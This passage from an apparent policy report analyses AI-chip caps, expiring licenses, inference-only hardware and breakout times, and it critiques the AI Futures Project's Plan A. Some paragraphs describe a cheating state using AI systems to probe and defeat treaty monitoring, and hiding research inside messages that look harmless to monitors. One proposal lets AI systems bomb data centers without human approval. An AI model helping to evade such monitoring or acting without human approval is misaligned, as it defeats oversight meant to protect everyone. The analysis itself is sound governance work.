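| License period | FLOP before expiry | Share of a 10²⁸ FLOP project |
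|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | All of it |
| 7 days | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | One-third |
| 1 day | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | One-twentieth |

Monthly licenses would be useless against a stock this large, and even daily ones would allow a computation about the size of Grok 4's training run. A license could instead permit a fixed number of operations, but a busy inference service also uses many operations, so the limit would have to be high.

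Short licenses make ordinary services fragile, since a network failure or a diplomatic quarrel could stop the chips in a hospital within a day. Who issues the licenses also matters. If the American government could issue them alone, the licenses would not slow an American breakout. If China had to approve each renewal, it could shut down the American AI industry at any time, which would bring licensing close to the "mutually assured compute destruction" in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*.

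The lock also has to resist a government that physically holds the chip and, in the American case, has legal power over the company that designed it. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial manufacturers to defend a chip against the manufacturers' own governments, and would treat any chip made abroad as untrustworthy even after an inspection. No one has published an estimate of how long a determined state would need to break a lock. The first chip might take months, and the rest very little time if the same method worked on them.

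Cankaya also notes that new AI hardware takes years to develop. Once chips with locks were available, they could make up 62 percent of the world's stock after one year and 85 percent after two, if the stock grew 2.6-fold a year. But the 14 million older American chips could still finish the example's project in three weeks on their own. A firmware update might add licenses to some of the older chips. Governments would have to control the rest another way or retire them.

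### Chips built only for inference

A more permanent approach is to make chips that can run models but can't readily train them. It would be difficult to remove the arithmetic that training needs without also impairing inference, because both consist mostly of multiplying large matrices, and developers can now train with the same 8-bit formats they use for inference. So the restriction would have to be in the memory or the links between chips.

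Removing all fast links would make inference much more expensive. A modern AI data center has one network that joins the chips within a rack and another that joins the racks. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's move from groups of 8 closely linked chips to groups of 72 was one of the main reasons the cost of running large models fell about 14-fold. An inference-only design would therefore probably keep the links within a rack and leave out those between racks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace this idea to a 2024 proposal for a "Fixed Set", a small group of chips tightly connected to each other but hard to connect to any others.

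A rack like this could still train smaller models. By Lucid's figures, a 72-chip rack performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 40 days. Scher and colleagues' agreement would allow no training run above that total, so racks that meet the design would still need monitoring. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take one rack about 1,100 years.

Less memory would make training harder too, because training a model takes 6 to 10 times as much memory as running it, according to Lucid. But a rack with less memory can serve fewer customers at once, which would raise the price of inference. Owners also couldn't move inference-only chips to research when they had few customers, or sell them to someone who wanted to train models.

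### What happens after a seizure

The delays in the next table are this report's estimates, since nobody has published a test of how quickly a state could remove these controls.

| Control | Readiness | Cost | Time to retrofit | Delay if a state removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic limit in software | Tested on four chips | A couple of person-weeks, no new equipment | Weeks | Hours |
| Traffic limit in hardware, fast network still installed | Early prototype | No published figure | Probably months | Days |
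| Pods with the fast network taken out | Design only | No published figure; may greatly slow agents | Probably months | Weeks to about three months |
| Taps and re-execution | Parts exist, but no complete system | Goal of less than 10%, ideally 1% | Goal of weeks or months; a year or more for copper | None |
| Expiring licenses | Needs new chips or firmware | Risk of losing service | Years for new chips | None until expiry, then unknown |
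| Chips without links between racks | Needs new chips | Less flexible hardware | Years | Possibly a year or more |

The estimate for pods comes from construction times. Finke's fastest frontier data center took about four months to build, including the network. Installing only the network in a finished building with working power and cooling should take less time. If every site needed new switches and cables at once, shortages could delay the last sites much longer, but the first might be ready in weeks.

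A state could shorten the wait by buying spare switches and optical cables in advance. An agreement would have to limit these spares along with the chips, and inspectors would have to check warehouses as well as data centers. Much of this equipment is harder to track than AI chips because other industries use it too.

Controls that owners could add to existing chips might extend conversion time to 90 days at best. In the worked example, that would double the permitted stock from 1.6 million to 3.2 million chips, less than a quarter of what the United States had at the end of 2025. A delay of 30 days would raise it to only 1.9 million. Retrofitted controls could make a cap less severe, but they seem unlikely to replace it.

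Chips that cannot be linked across racks might slow conversion without limiting scale. A state that wanted to train across many racks would have to replace its chips, and making millions of new ones could easily take longer than 180 days. This would protect strongly against a breakout that depended on one enormous training run, provided the state had few older chips left.

### When training looks like inference

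The main technical limit on all these controls is that developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are ordinary inference. Only the adjustment resembles traditional training, and it may need far fewer chips.

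Suppose inference makes up nine-tenths of a 10²⁸ FLOP project. Fourteen million inference-only chips could do that part in 19 days, leaving 10²⁷ FLOP for unrestricted chips. For that remainder to take at least 180 days, the state could have no more than 160,000 unrestricted chips. Finding undeclared chips would matter more, since a hidden stock of 300,000 unrestricted chips could do the remaining work in about three months.

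Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether interconnect limits would prevent this kind of training or the use of methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's parameters, which need less communication. Lucid also excludes reinforcement learning within a single pod from its estimates. Its 350-fold slowdown applies to training a new model much larger than the permitted ones, but a state might get what it wants by improving a permitted model.

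Inspectors could make such improvements harder to keep by regularly erasing each rack's memory and reloading only approved models. In a first test by Amodo, erasing a rack in a way inspectors could check took about 24 hours. Doing this once a week would use a seventh of the rack's capacity. Daily erasures would leave no time for customers unless the method became much faster.

Re-execution suits the problem better because it examines what each job does instead of how much data it sends. Inspectors could notice that a model was solving thousands of test problems for a grader. But an AI company might do the same to check its product's quality, and a customer's coding agent also attempts tasks and receives feedback. To tell these cases apart, inspectors would need to know what happened to the results afterward, possibly at another site.

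Automated AI researchers, which need no conversion time, are even harder to stop with these controls. Limiting links might slow their largest experiments, and taps might reveal what they were doing, but the researchers would still run at full speed.

### How growth raises the burden

Controls on conversion let the civilian stock of chips grow, but as it grows, inspectors have to account for a larger share of it. To rule out the diversion of 100,000 chips, they have to account for 99.5 percent of a stock of 20 million and 99.95 percent of a stock of 200 million. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the stock would grow from 20 million to 200 million in about two and a half years.

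Better algorithms would make the standard even stricter. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, about 7,000 chips could do after those two and a half years what 100,000 can do today, so inspectors would have to account for 99.996 percent of the 200 million. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the number falls to about 400 chips and the required share rises to 99.9998 percent.

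If a state has diverted 100,000 of 20 million chips, about 600 random checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If the same number were diverted from 200 million chips, inspectors would need about 6,000 checks. That is still a tiny fraction of the stock, so the number of inspections is not the main difficulty. These figures assume that inspectors know where all the declared chips are and that the state can't move the diverted ones to avoid inspection.

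False alarms are a bigger problem, because their number grows with the stock of chips. If a faulty sensor or a failed re-execution raises a false alarm for one chip in a thousand, a stock of 20 million produces 20,000 false alarms, compared with 100,000 real diversions. A stock of 200 million produces 200,000 false alarms, twice the same number of diversions. Most of the alarms inspectors investigated would then be malfunctions, and a state could more easily pass off a real diversion as a malfunction.

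The devices that slow conversion also have to work on almost every chip. If they failed on 1 percent of 200 million chips, 2 million would be uncontrolled. The worked example would allow a whole country only 1.6 million, so a state that had most of the uncontrolled chips could break out in less than 180 days without converting any.

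## Can compute keep growing if each side can destroy the other's quickly?

A cap and a delay on conversion are both ways to keep breakout slow. Rivals could also tolerate a fast breakout if they could detect it and destroy the chips faster. The AI Futures Project built *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) around this possibility. In the scenario, which the group offers as a recommendation rather than a forecast, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while the stock of AI chips grows enormously.

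### The case for more compute

Developers can improve AI by using more compute or by finding better methods. Plan A restrains the search for better methods and lets most progress come from more compute. As Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, both countries limit how capable AI may be, raise the limit together, and pause in the mid-2030s when AI reaches the level of top human experts.

The main reason for preferring compute to better methods is that methods leak. A researcher can explain a new training technique in an email, whereas stealing and running a million chips takes trucks, a building and a power supply. *Additional research for Plan A* argues that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. Plan A requires companies to publish their research so that outsiders can check it for danger. A covert project could read all of it and still lack the chips. The AI Futures Project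 says the covert project in its scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Under a strict cap, developers could improve AI only through better methods, which covert projects could copy.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo responds to the worry that a small covert project could still succeed. He argues that if a hidden project with very little compute could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects could probably do it in a few months, so anyone who fears the hidden project should fear an unrestrained race even more.

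Extra compute could also let developers use methods that make AI easier to control but less efficient. In the plan, this loss of efficiency is called a safety tax. Today's models, for example, write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language that people can read, known as chain of thought. A model that reasoned in "neuralese", its own internal numbers, might need less compute but would be much harder to monitor. Kokotajlo imagines a safe method that needs ten times as much compute. At the plan's initial growth rate of about fivefold a year, developers could make up the difference in 17 months. Under a freeze, they would have to accept much slower progress.

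Kokotajlo also suspects that new designs carry more risk than larger versions of existing ones, because they can break the techniques that keep AI under control. States also can't undo a discovery by destroying chips, because researchers would still remember it.

The plan doesn't simply wait for safer times, on the grounds that no agreement is likely to last that long. Astral Codex Ten points to New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia and the United States let lapse in 2026 after tensions over Ukraine. A slowdown of about a decade would be more useful if safety researchers could spend it working with many expert-level AI systems, which need a lot of compute.

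### Mutually assured compute destruction

The drawback is a compute overhang. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, both countries would resume the race with far more chips than they had in 2030. Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can destroy the chips the other has added since the agreement began.

Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange this and recommends using both. In one, each country issues the expiring licenses that keep the other's new chips running. In the other, the United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. If the agreement broke down, Chinese forces could move into the American sites, and American staff would presumably destroy the chips to keep China from taking them. Kokotajlo thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles hitting data centers near Washington.

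Each country would also keep an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage", beyond the reach of this mechanism. The reserves would roughly preserve the balance of compute from before the agreement. Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, gives each country's share.

| | Share of world compute in 2040 | Share of the reserves |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
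| China | 20% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 45% | 12% |

If both sides destroyed everything outside the reserves, the American advantage over China would rise from less than two to one back to ten to one.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, calls the arrangement a version of MAIM. Under MAIM, though, a government has to find its own way to sabotage a rival that is trying to protect its data centers. Plan A has both sides build the means of destruction in advance, which should greatly shorten the response time.

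One reader passed on a chatbot's estimate that Mongolia's entire grid can supply only about 2 gigawatts, enough to run fewer than 2 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of OpenAI's chips in 2025. The AI Futures Project replied that this much compute would need new power stations anyway, so companies might as well build them in Mongolia. thezvi quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, but thezvi doesn't consider this an especially hard problem if the economics work. Kokotajlo would let the negotiators pick other host countries.

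### A year of progress in two weeks

Davidson's critique concerns what happens if the agreement collapses and nobody destroys the chips. It starts from the plan's own growth rates, with compute growing by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. Davidson rounds this to 100-fold growth by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

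The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor *G*, the explosion therefore runs faster by a factor of

5^(log₁₀ *G*).

A 100-fold increase gives 5², or 25. A 10,000-fold increase gives 5⁴, or 625, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

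The result is quite sensitive to the factor of five. The table compares that factor with Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, and with the earlier formula for breakout time, in which ten times as many chips finish the work ten times as fast.

| Effect of ten times the compute | Explosion in 2030 | In 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times as fast (Gan) | 1 year | 5 weeks | 4 days |
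| 5 times as fast (AI Futures Project) | 1 year | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 10 times as fast (formula for breakout time) | 1 year | 4 days | 53 minutes |

Even the top row would leave rivals very little time by 2040. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some work can't go faster however many chips a state has. If researchers have to wait a week for a result, more compute doesn't shorten the wait. If 30 days of the original year were such waiting, the explosion would take about 43 days in 2033 and 31 in 2040, and further growth in compute would barely shorten it. Davidson's shortest times are probably too short for this reason, though nobody knows how much waiting automated researchers could avoid.

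Compute may also grow more slowly than the plan assumes. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on chipmaking equipment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. In Plan A, AI and robots speed up construction, which might overcome some of these limits. If compute grew only tenfold by 2033, the year would shrink to about ten weeks instead of two weeks.

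Davidson worries about an overhang of methods as well as chips. Companies in Plan A publish new methods even when regulators forbid their use, so a state that broke the agreement could adopt years of forbidden methods almost at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough compute for an intelligence explosion of their own. A government that feared that one of them was about to begin would be tempted to begin first.

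How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. If an intelligence explosion was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times as fast adds little danger. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the plan could make the danger much worse by supplying the missing compute, Davidson argues.

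### Detecting in time

If breakout takes two weeks, rivals have that long to notice, decide and destroy the chips. If it takes 14 hours, they would need to have made most of the decisions beforehand.

Davidson doubts that detection would be fast enough, since a delay of a few days could be too long. A state planning to cheat would first undermine the monitoring. It would then start an intelligence explosion in secret and keep copying the resulting models and discoveries to a safe place, so it would still have a head start after its rivals destroyed its data centers. Millions of AI systems with expert skills could help it find weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson therefore wants AI systems everywhere to have guardrails against this kind of work, but acknowledges that strengthening the monitoring requires looking for the same weaknesses.

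Kokotajlo proposes publishing the logs of research data centers as the work happens. Monthly inspections give a company up to a month to misbehave between visits, and a small group of officials may not understand what they see. If the logs were public, rival companies, foreign governments and independent researchers could all check them for violations. This might cut detection time from two to four weeks under a reporting system to hours, provided the logs are accurate.

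The logs would cover research, but data centers that serve customers would stay private, so a state could run automated researchers there and pass them off as a customer service. A reader also pointed out to the AI Futures Project that the plan's transparency document concedes a cheater could hide research inside messages that appear harmless to the monitors.

### Destroying in time

Taking a few days to destroy a rival's compute could also be too slow. Davidson imagines a state that secretly disables the locks on its chips, then disrupts its rival's military and flies in troops to defend its own data centers. An agreement could forbid the United States to station forces near Mongolia and forbid China to station them near Canada. That would make a defense harder to organize, but the agreement would have to cover a large area.

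Working locks would respond faster than troops, but the licenses would have to expire very quickly. Under the worked example's assumptions, 200 million H100-equivalents could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in one day, most of a 10²⁸ FLOP project. Hourly licenses would limit them to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before each renewal, but would make ordinary services even more fragile than daily licenses would.

The arrangement also becomes less secure when a third power catches up. If Europe reached the frontier, it might put some data centers within reach of China and others within reach of the United States. Neither country alone could then destroy all of Europe's compute. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China and Europe could instead cooperate on an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

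### Choosing to destroy

Davidson worries most about whether leaders would use their ability to destroy the other side's data centers. Under nuclear deterrence, a country holds back its missiles because it expects the other side to retaliate. If the same logic applied to data centers, China would leave American data centers alone to protect its own. A state that broke the agreement could then count on not being attacked, but Plan A needs it to expect an attack.

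Suppose the United States broke the agreement. If China attacked, both countries would lose their new data centers, and China's share of the remaining compute would fall. The United States might still have copies of its latest models. If China didn't attack, it would keep its economy and could join the race. To keep the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and expect the same in return. Davidson thinks this would eventually mean destroying most of the physical economy. By comparison, Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls that threatened only some of its sales.

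The decision depends on how dangerous China thinks the breakout is. A simple way to write the condition is

*p* × *r* × *L* > *E*,

where *p* is the probability that the breakout ends in catastrophe, *r* is the share of that danger that destruction would remove, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, and *E* is the economic cost of destruction. If a catastrophe costs 30 years of output and destruction costs three, China should act only if *p* is above 10 percent, even if destruction removes all the danger. If the United States would keep its models and still be half as dangerous afterward, the threshold rises to 20 percent. The cost *E* rises as the economy comes to depend on AI and robots, so the threat becomes less credible over the same years in which breakout becomes faster.

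Kokotajlo agrees that destruction would cost a huge amount and considers this desirable, because if it cost little, countries might use it in a quarrel over tariffs. He thinks countries should be willing to destroy compute only to prevent something worse, and should settle lesser dangers by ordinary diplomacy. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until both countries ban it.

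*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the AI Futures Project's plan for having no procedure for settling such disputes. Two countries that can cripple each other's economies would want to know the rules before they signed. Like Wildeford and Delaney, the critic notes that AI offers no signal as clear as a missile launch, so governments might expect someone to use the weapon for another reason. China might use it if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. A co-author of the plan replied that handling disputes case by case would still be much better than today's situation, and invited the critic to suggest a better procedure.

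Kokotajlo also concedes that the threat might fail. A new American president might let companies start an intelligence explosion because the companies seem to have made it safe. Other governments might doubt this but be too unsure to carry out a threat that would wreck the world economy. Kokotajlo thinks even this would be better than an immediate race, because the world would have had several more years to study the danger. This is a reasonable defense of the slowdown as a whole, but a weaker one of the extra compute, which would make the final stage faster.

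Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers if they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would remove the political delay and make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy.

### Freezing hardware and advancing software slowly

Davidson proposes a ban on new compute and chip factories as an alternative to building chips that everyone must be ready to destroy. AI would still improve slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, states would have to build data centers and factories before they could use them. Davidson leans toward starting this way but is not sure it is safer overall.

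The argument for freezing hardware first is that a freeze is easier to reverse than a buildup. Governments don't yet know whether they can verify compliance within hours, find covert projects or rely on each other to destroy compute. They can lift a freeze if they later decide they need more hardware, although building it would take a while. But if they build first and then learn that destruction doesn't work, they will have to dismantle factories and data centers that have become hugely valuable, which Davidson expects people to resist strongly.

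Davidson concedes that a compute freeze has two serious drawbacks. First, increasing compute is probably the safer way to make AI more capable, because developers can use large models with readable reasoning instead of smaller ones that think in neuralese. Developers would eventually have to learn to make neuralese safe anyway, but under a freeze they would have less capable AI to help them. Second, software leaks to covert projects. Better security would help, as would favoring methods that work only with a lot of compute, or designing software to run badly on chips outside the permitted data centers.

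A freeze also protects warning time only if software advances slowly, because better algorithms shorten breakout just as more chips do. Plan A's 100-fold growth over three years is about 4.6-fold a year. If software under a freeze improved faster than that, breakout would be shorter after three years than if governments had halted software progress and let compute grow. Epoch AI's best guess is that software improves tenfold a year, so even if a freeze slowed it somewhat, Davidson's alternative would probably also need controls on research.

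### How the plan's authors respond

The authors disagree with Davidson less than the contrast between the plans suggests. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that limiting compute instead of algorithms would address the overhang and be easier to enforce. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Davidson's proposal was "a very reasonable alternative plan" and that a ban on new data centers with more progress in algorithms would make him very happy. He still prefers more compute, mainly because governments can reverse it and developers can use the extra compute for safer methods.

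Some readers wanted to go further. One, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, thought heavy restrictions on compute could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving. The project replied that this was one of about five plans competing with its own. Another reader proposed destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories, so that a renewed race would take 10 to 20 years to reach today's frontier. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that 100,000 hidden chips, which would give a country little advantage in Plan A, might be decisive in a world with almost no others. The reader expected spies to find a hidden chip project and thought many of its chips would wear out after about five years.

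The authors are less favorable toward a simple cap. One of them estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future if the world carries out Plan A well for ten years, 50 percent if harsh compute caps slow all AI work equally for ten years, and 20 percent with no slowdown. The caps also slow safety research because regulators in that scenario can't distinguish it from work that makes AI more capable.

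These estimates are personal judgments, and they compare a good version of Plan A with a crude version of a cap. A cap with compute set aside for safety research, or Davidson's freeze, might score well above 50 percent. The estimates also assume that both slowdowns last the full ten years. The same author cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within that time. A collapse would be more dangerous after ten years of building chips than after ten years under a cap, unless the chips were destroyed.

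### What evidence could decide

Much of the disagreement depends on how strongly compute limits AI research. If compute is the main limit, covert projects with few chips are weak, but a large overhang is very dangerous. If researchers can make rapid progress with few chips, the overhang adds less danger, but covert projects that copy published methods become a greater threat. Either finding would strengthen one of Plan A's arguments and weaken another. Developers could measure compute's effect fairly directly by giving automated researchers different amounts of it and comparing their progress.

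How much Davidson's freeze would leak also depends on which improvements a small project could copy. If most of them work only at large scale, as the earlier experiments on small models suggest, the freeze would leak less than the paper warns.

The size of the safety tax is also uncertain. If readable reasoning takes 20 percent more compute, developers could still use it under a freeze. The case for more chips is considerably stronger if it takes ten times as much compute, at least until someone finds a safe method that needs less.

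Engineers could test the monitoring and the locks by hiring teams to defeat them, and governments could time each step of a response in exercises. Neither side has published results from such tests on a complete system. Exercises would be weaker evidence of whether leaders would choose to destroy much of their own economy, since the players wouldn't bear the losses.

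## Would rival states accept a cap and keep to it?

Under a cap, the United States would have to give up far more AI compute than China, because it has about seven times as much. In return, each country would get more warning, because its rival would need longer to break out. Each government would weigh the chips it gives up against that extra warning before signing, and the balance would depend heavily on how negotiators divide the total compute allowed.

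### Who has the chips

The customs-based shares imply that the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China had 2 million. The other 18 percent of the world's stock, about 3.6 million, was spread over many countries. The gap is widening. 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, puts the United States' share of new AI compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent.

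Whether a cap counts chips or computing power matters to both sides. 何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. A treaty that counted chips would therefore give China about half as much compute for the same allowance.

Counting by owner would also hurt China if its quota were based on its current stock of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. China could raise its quota by declaring its smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's figures omit. Inspectors would welcome the declarations, but the United States would be rewarding China for evading American export controls.

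### Three ways to divide a cap

Negotiators could give every country the same ceiling, set ceilings in proportion to current stocks, or let every country's stock grow at the same rate. The table uses the worked example's assumptions, including that the project needs 10²⁸ FLOP.

| Rule | US chips | Chinese chips | US breakout time | Chinese breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, end of 2025 | 14 million | 2 million | 21 days | 145 days |
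| Equal ceilings | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 180 days | 180 days |
| Proportional ceilings, after an 89 percent cut | 1.6 million | 230,000 | 180 days | 3.5 years |
| Equal growth, after two years of yearly doubling | 56 million | 8 million | 5 days | 36 days |

Equal ceilings would strongly favor China. The United States would give up 12.4 million chips to lengthen China's breakout time by only about five weeks, while China would give up 400,000 chips to lengthen American breakout time by more than five months. China would still be at a disadvantage because its developers have further to go. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead.

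Countries with few chips would gain too, since they could keep adding chips until they reached the cap. Ten American allies at the cap would have 16 million chips between them, so China might insist on a single cap for the whole alliance.

Proportional ceilings favor the United States. A freeze at present stocks would take no chips from anyone, but it would leave China with 21 days of warning of an American breakout. If both countries cut their stocks by 89 percent, the United States would give up 12.4 million chips and gain about three years of extra warning. China would give up 1.8 million and gain five months, the same as under equal ceilings. China would also have to agree in writing to remain permanently inferior. Japan did this in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. It later gave notice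 to end the treaty. A proportional rule also gives both countries a reason to buy as many chips as possible before inspectors count them.

Equal growth is probably the easiest rule for states to accept and the worst for warning time. No state has to give up chips, and the American lead stays at seven to one, though the gap grows from 12 million chips to 48 million. China's breakout time falls by the most days, from 145 to 36, while the American breakout time falls to five days, which leaves a rival hardly any time to act. The rule might not restrain China at all if export controls already hold its growth below the permitted rate.

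A compromise could fall between the first two rules. If the United States kept 1.6 million chips and China 800,000, American breakout would take 180 days and Chinese breakout a year. Each country would gain at least five months of warning, but the United States would still give up ten times as many chips as China.

### Would a cap help the follower catch up?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that China has reason to want limits on AI because it is behind in both models and hardware and would benefit if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They also expect it to cheat, because American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure its own people ignored it.

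Supporters of a halt accept part of this argument. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, whose members drafted the agreement with the 16-chip limit, writes that a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail because the second country would catch up and keep going. A mutual cap is different if both sides obey it, because proportional ceilings preserve the leader's hardware advantage. In Gan's model, a weaker follower also slows down when the leader stops, because it has less to copy.

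The objection that China might cheat is harder to dismiss, especially if the caps are equal. If both countries declared 1.6 million chips and China hid another 660,000, the median estimate of how many smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025, it would have about 40 percent more than the United States. At today's stock levels, China would still be far behind even with those hidden chips.

Dodge and Hochberg also point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles. The other parties knew about the violations but did nothing because they lacked the political will. The example raises more doubt about how states would use their response time than about whether they would detect a violation. A cap can give a government six months to act, but the government may still lack the will to do so.

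### Can a treaty count an industrial input?

Dodge and Hochberg's broader objection is that arms control works by counting weapons, and AI is not a weapon. They describe it as a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and electricity, none of which they think a treaty can inspect or limit. One model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any change that an inspector could see in a country's inventory. (They note that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

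This is a good argument against a treaty that bans harmful uses. It is weaker against a cap on chips, because inspectors would not need to know what each chip was doing. Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges even though the centrifuges could serve both civilian and military purposes. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking hardware. They want strict export controls on everything from chips to cloud access, and a government can't keep chips away from China without knowing where they go.

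They acknowledge that the United States enforces its export controls on AI chips poorly. In one case, Singapore charged three men with misleading sellers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. If the United States can't track its own companies' exports, inspectors might struggle to count a hostile government's chips. But a treaty could give inspectors access to factories and data centers that customs officers don't have.

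The objection is strongest for talent and finished models. A compute cap covers neither, and both can shorten the time to breakout even if the number of chips stays the same.

### Countries outside the agreement

A treaty between the United States and China alone would leave out 3.6 million H100-equivalents. If their owners could pool them, they could finish the example's project in about 80 days. The rest of the world also plans to build much more. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts in large projects outside the United States, China and Europe. At the efficiency of OpenAI's chips in 2025, that could power about 21 million H100-equivalents, roughly the world's stock at the end of that year.

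Companies would have to fill those data centers with chips from the same few suppliers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team therefore argues that a coalition doesn't need every country as long as it controls the chips, the factories and access to cloud computing. Its members, including the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands, would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to anyone outside. Existing chips in other countries would gradually wear out. Countries that already own many chips would have to join, but most of them depend on trade with the United States or China.

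Under the team's plan, members would get access to the coalition's data centers for beneficial uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services, then sanctions, and eventually sabotage if they moved toward superintelligence. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

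Dodge and Hochberg mention a precedent that counts against the rewards, President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program. Under the program, the United States and its partners shared nuclear technology and training for peaceful use, and some of it ended up in weapons programs. Sharing access to a supervised data center is safer than sharing the hardware because the host can cut off a customer, but it could still help foreign researchers gain experience.

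Better algorithms are the main threat to MIRI's plan. The team concedes that research outside the coalition could cancel the coalition's compute advantage, but thinks this would take a country with few chips many years. That may be optimistic. A country with 100,000 chips would need eight years to perform 10²⁸ FLOP today. If methods improved tenfold in a year, it could then get the same result in less than ten months. However, the tenfold rate depends on research across the whole industry, and progress would be much slower if the agreement stopped most of that research.

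The coalition also needs China. Without China, the other members could still restrict chip sales, but they would be restricting their main rival without its consent, as the United States already does.

### Export controls as a one-sided cap

US export controls require American companies to get a license to sell advanced AI chips to China, and they limit China's access to the memory and machinery it needs to make its own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

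The United States can loosen or tighten this cap on its own, and it did both within a year. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory. The rule that followed in January could permit up to a million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States then tightened its chip restrictions again just before Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in November.

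Decisions about chip exports affect breakout time considerably. Adding a million H200s to China's stock at the end of 2025 would have cut its breakout time from 145 days to 96, and three million would have cut it to 58. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Smugglers still get chips into China despite the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally permit, according to Epoch AI. Rented chips are less useful for a breakout because the owner or the host government can switch them off once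 they notice it.

The main difference between a mutual cap and export controls is that a cap slows both countries. Export controls lengthen only China's breakout time, so only American officials get more warning. China still has to plan for a three-week American breakout, which may tempt it to sabotage American data centers on weak evidence. The controls also give China no reason to admit inspectors or declare its chips, and a strong reason to hide smuggled ones. A treaty that slowed China by the same amount as export controls could therefore still help the United States detect a breakout earlier.

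The United States, though, would give up much less with export controls than with a treaty, because it would lose some sales but make no cuts at home. Dodge and Hochberg prefer export controls for other reasons. They expect China to cheat on any treaty, and they think only one-sided denial is likely to give the United States an advantage. But they cite estimates that the West's control over the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. If those estimates are right, the United States has more to offer China now than it will have in the 2030s, and it could trade looser controls for inspections and a cap.

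### How agreements end

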